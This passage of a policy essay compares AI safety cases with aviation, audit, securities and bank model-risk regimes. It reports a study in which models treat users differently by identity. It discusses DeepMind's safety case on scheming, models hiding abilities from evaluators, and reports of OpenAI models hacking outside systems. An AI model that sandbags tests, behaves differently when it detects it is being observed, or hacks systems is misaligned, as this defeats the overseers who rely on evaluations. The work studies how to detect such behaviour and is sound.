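In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, on whether models treat people differently depending on who they seem to be. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude saw each identity through its programming tool, Claude Code, in an e-mail address, a folder name and a short memory file with the person's name and background.

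Every identity had the same tasks, with about 100 items in each. Claude said what it would do in an ethical dilemma and then predicted whether it would actually do it. It also estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded answers, and responded to borderline requests. The researchers then compared each identity's average with that of ordinary Americans.

With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident about hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users. Claude showed 7.3 points less suspicion toward Askell's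 borderline requests and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. It showed 14 points more suspicion toward those of Emily Bender, a linguist and AI critic, and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Claude refused well-known AI people outright about as often as it refused ordinary users.

The team then presented the user as Askell to 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6, for example, did so in 64% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned it in under 3% of cases, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

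This matters for the 3/*n* rule because a safety researcher testing from a work account may not be a representative user. If the failure rate differed between testers and attackers by a tenth of a percentage point, that difference would be ten times the rate that 30,000 trials without a failure are supposed to rule out. If dangerous requests followed the same pattern, tests under Askell's name would make the model look less safe than it is for most people, and tests under Bender's would make it look safer.

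The study does not show that this happens with plainly dangerous requests. It mostly measured answers to fixed prompts, and pilot runs found no effect on several tasks that were more clear-cut. Developers could still reduce the problem cheaply by running the same tests under many ordinary identities. It is harder to tell whether the model has detected the test in some other way. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants auditors to sample models when the models do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems.

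### Cases that developers have published

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and reported that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

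Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They praised the case as unusually explicit but found that it did not define "severe harm" or describe the system it covered. It was meant for "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

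The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth. They cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. This is a good counterexample, since one bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide it. Their example of a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 is weaker, because they had themselves set the bar for severe harm at $1 billion in losses. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one.

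In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report intended as roughly a complete case about the risks from misaligned models. In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Its first regular Risk Report, of February 2026, covered several kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research. Like safety cases, these documents present an argument from evidence to a conclusion about risk. But a claim that risk is "very low" is hard to refute unless the developer also says what observation would show it to be false.

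Feakins and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that most safety-case research on frontier AI treats the case as something to write when a model is ready for release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and testing is only one step. On this view, a safety case about biological weapons should begin with the choice of training data, continue through training and filters, and be updated for as long as anyone uses the model.

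Customers need safety cases too. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working alongside people. The company would need to know what it could safely assume about the model, much as a carmaker relies on evidence from its brake supplier. Frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases that customers could use in this way.

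### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe, according to a speech by the inquiry's leader, Haddon-Cave (2013), *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The aircraft's safety case had taken four years to produce and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave's report, the Nimrod Review, called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes this passage and adds that Haddon-Cave found problems in a significant proportion of the Ministry of Defence's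 other safety cases.

Frontier developers could make the same mistake, because none of their models has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale their frameworks describe. AI also makes the paperwork easier to produce, and Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can appear coherent even when no one at the company properly understands the system. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

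Defenders reply that the Nimrod safety case failed because people did it badly. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a suitable assessment would have identified the risks from modifications such as air-to-air refuelling. Haddon-Cave (2017) did not give up on the method either, and said in a lecture to the nuclear industry that building a safety case could be tedious or rewarding, depending on attitude. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

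These replies show that a good safety case can prevent accidents, but they do not much help outsiders recognise a bad one. The DeepMind reviewers' approach seems more useful for that. They tried to show that the system was unsafe and wrote three counter-arguments. Barrett and colleagues would also test the decision-makers by asking them to explain the case, predict what would happen if something changed, and say what would change their minds. They have drafted such tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

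### Who can refuse a safety case

The Ministry of Defence operated the Nimrod and also accepted its safety case. Civil regimes separate these roles by law, so an operator who writes a weak case risks losing permission to operate. No regulator had to accept DeepMind's case or Anthropic's reports before staff and customers could use the models. Some AI laws now include powers to block a model, but a regulator would also need people who can judge a safety case. Four person-months of work for one round of review is a lot when Anthropic issues a new Risk Report every three to six months.

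The August report suggests what a power to refuse might change. Anthropic asked its Mythos 5 model to review the draft, and one of the model's criticisms was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worthwhile to address this one in more detail given more time, but published the report anyway. In a similar situation, an offshore regulator could have withheld acceptance until the operator had done the work.

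## Financial audit, internal control and securities disclosure

US law makes an auditor's signature hard to do without, although auditors lack an offshore regulator's power to keep a platform closed by refusing its safety case. Companies that sell shares to the public must file audited accounts, and a company that cannot get a clean opinion may lose its stock market listing. Six AI companies mostly copied the structure of this system when they agreed to new safety controls at the White House in September 2026.

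### How a financial audit works

Suppose a software company makes $200 million a year before tax. Its managers prepare the accounts under US accounting rules, which specify, for example, when a three-year subscription counts as revenue. These rules are also the auditor's criteria. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, recognises them under its legal power over listed companies' accounts.

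The auditor next sets materiality, the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts. Many auditors start from 5% of pre-tax profit, or $10 million in this case. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 that smaller errors can also be material, for instance if they turn a loss into a profit or hide an illegal payment.

The auditor then works out where errors or fraud could enter the accounts. For example, a salesperson might record a sale before the customer has signed. The company probably has an internal control against this, such as software that blocks an invoice until a second employee has matched it to a signed contract. The auditor samples invoices from across the year and checks that someone matched each one. Controls can fail, so the auditor also checks the figures directly, perhaps by asking a sample of customers what they owe.

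At the end of the audit, the auditor adds up the errors found, estimates how many more there are outside the samples, and asks managers to correct them. If the remaining errors are immaterial, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion, meaning the accounts are fair in all material respects. The auditor can also give a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except for a stated matter), give an adverse opinion (they are not fair), or decline to give an opinion because there is too little evidence.

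At most large listed companies, the auditor gives an opinion on the company's internal controls as well as its accounts. A control flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts is called a material weakness, and the auditor must report it even if the accounts turn out to be correct. AI assessors could do the same. For example, they could have called the year-long gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters a material weakness, even though the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

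### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. Auditors break it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's checks then miss it too. Audit risk is the product of the three. Suppose the auditor assumes that an error is certain to arise, thinks the controls would miss it half the time, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% = 5%. Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only adjust detection risk, by designing checks that miss a material error no more than 10% of the time.

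This decides how much work the auditor has to do. Say customers owe the company $500 million and the auditor wants to catch an overstatement of $10 million, or 2% of the total. The auditor can draw individual dollars at random and examine the invoice each belongs to. The chance that *n* draws all miss the false 2% is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 10% after about 115 draws.

| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Draws needed (approximate) |
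|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 150 |
| 50% | 10% | 115 |
| 20% | 25% | 70 |

The numbers are approximate, because auditors often rate the terms only as high, medium or low, and nobody measures how many clean opinions are wrong. The risk that a clean opinion is wrong is also higher than 5%. In a hundred companies like the one above, 50 would have correct accounts and 50 would have wrong ones, and the auditor would miss five of the wrong ones. So five of the 55 clean opinions, or about 9%, would be wrong.

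### The same formula for a safety framework

The formula carries over fairly well to a compliance review. Suppose a developer claims that it tested and safeguarded every model as its framework requires. Inherent risk is the chance that staff under deadline pressure skip an important step, which is probably high at a company that often releases models and rewrites its rules. Control risk is the chance that the internal safety team misses the lapse, and detection risk is the chance that the outside reviewer misses it too. A reviewer could make rough estimates from past lapses and how well the internal team caught them.

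Financial auditors can also rely on records that staff make as each transaction happens. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight of AI begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. For a safety framework, such a record would be a dated note of what the decision-makers knew when they approved a model, written before anyone knew how the release would go.

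An adequacy review is much harder to fit into the formula. Inherent risk would be the chance that the model could cause a catastrophe without safeguards, and control risk would be the chance that the safeguards fail to prevent it. As with safety cases, the assessor has no base rate for the worst outcomes.

The multiplication also requires detection risk to be the chance that the auditor misses an error *that the controls have already missed*. A financial auditor can write to the client's bank, which has its own records, so a mistake in the client's books will rarely fool the auditor as well. But an AI assessor might rerun the developer's tests. If the model hides an ability from the developer in those tests, it will probably hide it from the assessor too. Detection risk for that ability is then close to 100%, and the risk of a wrong conclusion is about 50% instead of 5%.

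Financial auditors can measure materiality in money. Two errors that overstate profit by $4 million and $7 million add up to $11 million, which is over the auditor's limit. An assessor of a safety framework has no common unit for adding an evaluation finished three days late to a year of unfiltered contractor chats. The assessor could instead ask whether a lapse would have changed the decision of a reasonable customer or government, or whether it changed the developer's own risk ratings. The unfiltered chats led Anthropic to raise one of its ratings, so it evidently thought the lapse was large enough to affect its conclusion. Assessors could start treating every lapse that changes a published rating as material now, though a developer could weaken this rule by using fewer and broader ratings.

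### Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley and the PCAOB

Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves, mainly through peer review. Enron, a Houston energy company, moved debts and losses into partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had given it clean audit opinions throughout. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began its inquiry.

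Peer review did not expose the problem. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte, a rival firm, had reviewed its work and given it a clean result. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients.

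Another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, disclosed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud that June. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. Chief executives must now personally certify their companies' accounts, and one who wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. Managers must assess their companies' internal controls every year. Independent directors hire the auditor, who may not sell the client most kinds of consulting. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes their standards, inspects their work and can bar them from auditing listed companies.

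The PCAOB reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had signed without enough evidence, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors pick riskier audits, and a poor audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Still, these auditors have agreed rules, a century of practice and a regulator that can end their business. AI assessors who start without any of this will probably do worse.

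Some auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. Former PCAOB staff leaked to KPMG which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect, and KPMG staff went back over those files before the inspections. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A frontier developer that learned in advance which of its records an assessor would sample could also go back over them before the assessment.

Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange hired auditors before any federal law required it, because investors wanted audits and the companies needed money. People who want to rely on existing assurance can cite this precedent, and customers and insurers may come to demand the same of AI developers. But the profession's voluntary system of standards and peer reviews still passed Andersen. Congress then had to give an outside body, the PCAOB, power over auditors, and the public knows the deficiency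 rates the PCAOB finds only because the law lets its inspectors open the files. The assurance regime most often taken as a model therefore depends on its own statute, and an AI developer's voluntary adoption of its methods would not give outside inspectors the same legal powers.

Congress kept the accounting rules and most of the audit method but changed who controlled the auditors. This is close to the middle position between relying on existing assurance regimes and passing dedicated AI laws, so it only partly supports the case for dedicated laws.

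### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short agreement on AI safety. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. These companies are half of the twelve that METR found had published safety frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frameworks, did not sign.

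Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same document, since reports under each list the same signatories and four layers and quote the same sentences. "Super intelligence" is only the administration's term for AI, which Trump adopted by executive order that day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

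The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
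2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They acknowledged that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but promised to take them either way.

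The companies set no dates in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

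Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He ran the SEC when it penalised KPMG, so he knows how the system for listed companies works. The table compares that system with the accord.

| | Listed company's accounts | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accounting rules that the SEC recognises | Minimum internal standards, due in January |
| Managers | Assess controls yearly and certify the accounts | Put "robust" controls in place |
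| Internal checks | Internal audit department | Internal team |
| Outside assessor | Audit firm that the PCAOB registers and inspects | Any independent "auditor or evaluator" |
| Board | Independent directors hire and oversee the auditor | Independent committee receives reports |
| Result | Public opinion on the accounts | Reports to the board committee |
| Penalty for failure | Fines, loss of listing, prison for fraud | None |

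The accord's structure is sensible and resembles the financial controls of a large company. The internal team can catch mistakes before the auditor arrives, and the committee lets the auditor report to someone other than the people who built the model. The first layer also includes an unusually concrete requirement, that developers ensure their models do not hack. A developer whose model breaks into another company's computers has plainly failed to meet it.

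The third layer is narrow because the auditor assesses only whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A filter designed to stop only crude requests for help with a weapon could work as intended and still let every clever request through. Even a SOC 2 audit would go further, because the auditor would have to judge the filter's design. The accord does not specify what counts as a material failure, how much evidence the auditor needs, or who decides whether an auditor is independent.

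The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against, whereas ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria first. A careful audit firm could use January to help plan the work, but it would have to avoid writing the standards it will later apply.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg told reporters much the same. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

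Trump called the White House's agreement with major AI developers "morally binding" and argued that the models' complexity makes it hard for outsiders to get into them. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation, and a change in the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

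Trump is right that the models are hard to inspect, but that seems a better argument for expert inspectors than for self-policing. Enron's partnerships were also complex, which helped to hide the losses.

Supporters have a better argument about speed. The companies set their first deadlines about two months after signing, while Congress was at an impasse over AI. Congress did pass Sarbanes-Oxley within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, but only after a second huge fraud and with almost no one opposed. Even people who want a law may find an accord worth having now, since it would give auditors practice and produce draft standards that legislators could later use.

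The internal team's effectiveness depends largely on whether anyone acts on its warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies already follow several of the practices in the accord. If a developer's managers went ahead despite warnings from its safety staff, forming another team will not fix the problem. The board committee might, if the team can report to it directly, but the accord lets each company decide whether to allow that.

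### False statements to investors

The accord has no penalties, but a developer that lies about its safety framework can already break the law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement before selling shares to the public. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives people outside the safety team a strong reason to check the company's safety claims.

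Anthropic, for example, warned in the prospectus it filed in 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Reuters reported and Basu relates. It also told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Its November announcement about AI-accelerated research came in an amendment to the same filing. Suppose a developer in Anthropic's position wrote in its prospectus that filters covered every route to its models, when they had been off on one platform for a year. An investor could win a lawsuit if a court found that the gap would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

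Many claims about AI safety are opinions, such as a statement that the risk is "very low". The Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that called its risk very low there without mentioning that its own experts disagreed could therefore be liable, depending on the context. Federal law normally gives companies some protection for forecasts, but Congress excluded those made in initial public offerings.

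Any company that raises money, public or private, is liable if it knowingly or recklessly deceives investors about something material. This includes OpenAI, which has delayed its listing.

The SEC's case against Boeing is a precedent for applying securities law to safety claims. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, though it already knew that part of the flight control software posed a safety problem. A second MAX crashed five months later. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that the SEC can act on statements about engineering, but here it did so only after 346 people had died.

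The software company SolarWinds posted a security statement on its website that resembles a safety framework even more closely. It described the company's password rules and access controls. The SEC sued in 2023, alleging that SolarWinds staff knew the statement was untrue. In 2024 a judge allowed that claim to go ahead but rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity broke the law on internal accounting controls, because that law concerns financial accounting. The SEC dropped the case in 2025. If other judges agree with the ruling, an investor could sue over a false description of a developer's safeguards, but the SEC could not use the accounting controls law to demand better safeguards.

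### False statements to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. It has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. It could treat a safety framework the same way if customers relied on it, since both are voluntary documents that a company writes for itself. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law.

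It is unclear whether the FTC would do so now. Duball notes that Trump left the agency out when he listed those that would deal with AI misuse. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines.

The FTC can also require outside assessments of a company as part of a settlement. Facebook had to accept them every two years after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy, but they did not work well. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective over the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The public heard the full story only in 2018, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019. Although the settlement legally required the assessments, the assessor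 still examined a privacy programme that Facebook had designed.

Securities and consumer law both apply to statements a company has made. Neither can require a developer to write a framework, set its capability thresholds at a safe level, or hold back a model it has described honestly. They also give assessors no general right of entry before something has gone wrong. Both protect investors and customers, but a biological attack or a large hack would also harm many people who are neither.

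They may even encourage developers to promise less. A company that promises to stop development at a certain threshold can be sued if it carries on, but it is much safer legally if it says only that it "expects" to have adequate safeguards and really does expect this. Lawyers who review a framework before a share sale will probably notice the difference and may advise the company to replace firm commitments with statements of expectation.

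## Bank supervision and power over critical suppliers

Bank supervisors can read a bank's files and question its staff while everything appears to be going well, without waiting for someone to make a false statement. At the largest American banks, some examiners work on site all year, an arrangement that some proposed AI laws would copy. Supervisors also have long experience with a problem that safety frameworks share. Large banks build their own mathematical models of risk and use them to calculate how much capital they need, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that underestimates its risks can operate with less capital, so it profits from underestimating them.

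### Independent validation and effective challenge

For fifteen years, American banks based their approach to model risk on a document called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The British counterpart, for banks that use their own models to set their capital, is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

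Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which mortgage borrowers will default. Its staff first record the model in an inventory, along with its purpose, assumptions, known limits and the names of the people who will check it. The PRA expects the inventory to include models under development and retired models. The bank then ranks the model by its complexity and how much money depends on it, and gives the highest-ranked models the most scrutiny.

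Validators who had no part in building the model examine its theory and data, run further tests, and recommend whether to approve it. Once the bank is using the model, staff compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If the predictions become less accurate, the bank can adjust the results, restrict the model's use or rebuild the model.

The American agencies call the principle behind this "effective challenge". The people who criticise a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The PRA expects validators and developers to report to different managers, and validators to have access to the board. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole system.

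A frontier developer could adopt most of these practices now. A complete inventory of its models would reveal any unreleased model that management had left out of a SOC 2 audit. Giving staff the standing to challenge management may be harder, judging by reports that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal security warnings.

The best-known American guidance on model risk has limited force. The agencies write that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In a footnote, they exclude generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover the kind of model that frontier developers sell. They leave banks to work out suitable controls for these models. The agencies plan to ask for information on them, according to KPMG's *Model risk management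 revised interagency guidance*.

The PRA's definition of a model is broader and allows for qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so a language model that grades loan applications could fall within it. But SS1/23 also consists of expectations, not binding rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), an April amendment, clarified that a bank does not have to meet those expectations to get an internal model approved. The PRA discussed how to apply the principles to AI with 21 firms in October 2025. At separate roundtables, most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, according to a text reposted by RegAlert.

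### The Basel backtest

Supervisors have a much stricter test for models of trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets out the rules in *Internal models approach*. National authorities then put the committee's standards into law.

Every day the bank estimates a loss so large that it should exceed it on only 1% of days. Say the estimate is £10 million. If the bank loses £12 million the next day, the supervisor counts an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The number of exceptions determines a multiplier, which scales up the capital requirement that the bank's models produce:

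- **Green zone (0 to 4 exceptions):** the multiplier is 1.50.
- **Amber zone (5 to 9), formerly called yellow:** it rises in steps from 1.70 to 1.92.
- **Red zone (10 or more):** it is 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

A bank that goes from green to red therefore needs a third more capital for the same modelled risk.

Luck also affects the number of exceptions. If losses exceed the estimate with probability *p* each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of those days. The table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

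| Days on which losses really exceed the estimate | Average exceptions a year | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19% | 80.5% |

The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would reliably separate accurate models from inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of those that fail twice as often as they should. A bank whose model falls in the amber zone can present more evidence about it.

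A rough calculation shows how this discourages a bank from understating its risk. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution and the bank lowers all its loss estimates by 12%, which cuts its capital requirement by 12%. Losses will then exceed the estimate on about 2% of days. If that produces five exceptions, the multiplier rises by 13%, which almost exactly cancels the saving. Averaged over all possible numbers of exceptions, the bank would still need about 4% less capital than an honest one, because it would often stay in the green zone by luck. The remaining deterrence has to come from the bank's fear of losing permission to use the model.

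The Committee has also closed some easy ways to cheat. For example, if a bank cannot calculate its loss or its estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception. A similar rule for AI would count every day a developer's filter or log was off as a failure, even if no one found harm. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have recorded about a year of failures on its contractor platforms.

### Why catastrophes leave no such record

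The backtest works because markets produce a result every day and the bank cannot choose it. Nobody has a record like this for catastrophes caused by AI. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of one at 1 in 1,000, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 99% of the time at the developer's rate and 90% of the time at the true rate, so a quiet decade is very weak evidence for the lower figure. The first exception would be the catastrophe itself, and a higher capital requirement would come too late to prevent it.

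Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem. Their backtest counts exceptions regardless of size, so a loss of £11 million and a loss of £1 billion each count once. For loans, the Basel rules aim to cover a loss so large that it should happen only about once in a thousand years, and nobody can backtest that either. The Committee therefore set the formula itself and let banks supply inputs that supervisors can check, such as how likely each borrower is to default.

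AI regulators could borrow that idea. They could ask a developer to predict how many ways outside testers will find around its filters in a month, or how its next model will score on a test of hacking ability, and then count how often it was too optimistic. A developer that is regularly surprised by small failures deserves less trust when it says a large one is unlikely. Someone outside the company would have to do the counting, because a developer can influence how hard anyone looks. Regulators would still have to judge how much they can infer about large failures from a good record on small ones.

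### German banks and their own risk estimates

The inputs that banks supply may be wrong even when supervisors can check them. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks use their own estimates of the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A higher estimate meant a higher capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used German central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 1,603 banks. Only 45 large banks chose to use their own models, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

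The supervision was fairly demanding. Before a bank could use a model to set its capital, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Afterwards it had to validate the model every year and correct it if the estimates did not match actual defaults.

Supervisors approved one portfolio of loans at a time, so Behn and colleagues could compare default estimates that affected a bank's capital with estimates that did not. For example, a manufacturer might have borrowed from two of these banks when only one had approval for the relevant portfolio. Both banks estimated the manufacturer's chance of default, but only the estimate from the bank with approval affected that bank's capital. The two estimates should have been about the same, because a default on one loan normally puts the borrower in default on all of them.

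Banks' estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year were 22–29% lower where they affected capital requirements, which reduced those requirements by 12.5–17.5%. Yet losses on those loans were similar or higher, as were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculated that if banks had used actual default rates, the capital required for all loans under the new approach would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

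Banks that were short of capital, and so had more to gain, reported lower risk estimates for the same firms. The mismatch between capital and losses was also worse where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs. But estimates did not fall when an existing loan moved to the new approach, so staff do not seem to have simply marked the numbers down. The models did worst on loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They do not allege fraud or weigh the missing capital against the benefits of the extra lending.

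The comparison within firms makes it hard to blame the gap on riskier customers or a bad economy. It is also discouraging for frontier AI, because German supervisors had legal powers and thousands of loans to check, yet still approved risk models that underestimated risk. An AI developer's staff choose which dangerous abilities to test for and how hard to try to elicit them. Those choices could drift towards reassuring results without anyone falsifying anything. Such a bias would not determine every result, since Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in 2026 that they had met inconvenient thresholds. To look for it, a regulator could copy the German comparison and ask a team with no stake in the release to rate the same AI model.

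The later Basel III rules limit how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Once the rules are fully in force, those models cannot push the bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. This limit is possible only because supervisors have a standard formula. An AI regulator who rejected a developer's risk estimate would have no comparable formula to use instead.

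### Reaching the developer through its customers

All these powers apply to banks. If a bank buys access to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the PRA expects the bank to make sure someone has validated the model to the bank's own standards. The American agencies admit that a supplier may not hand over its code, data or methods. A bank can test how the model handles its own loan applications, but it would struggle to find out whether the developer's security would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

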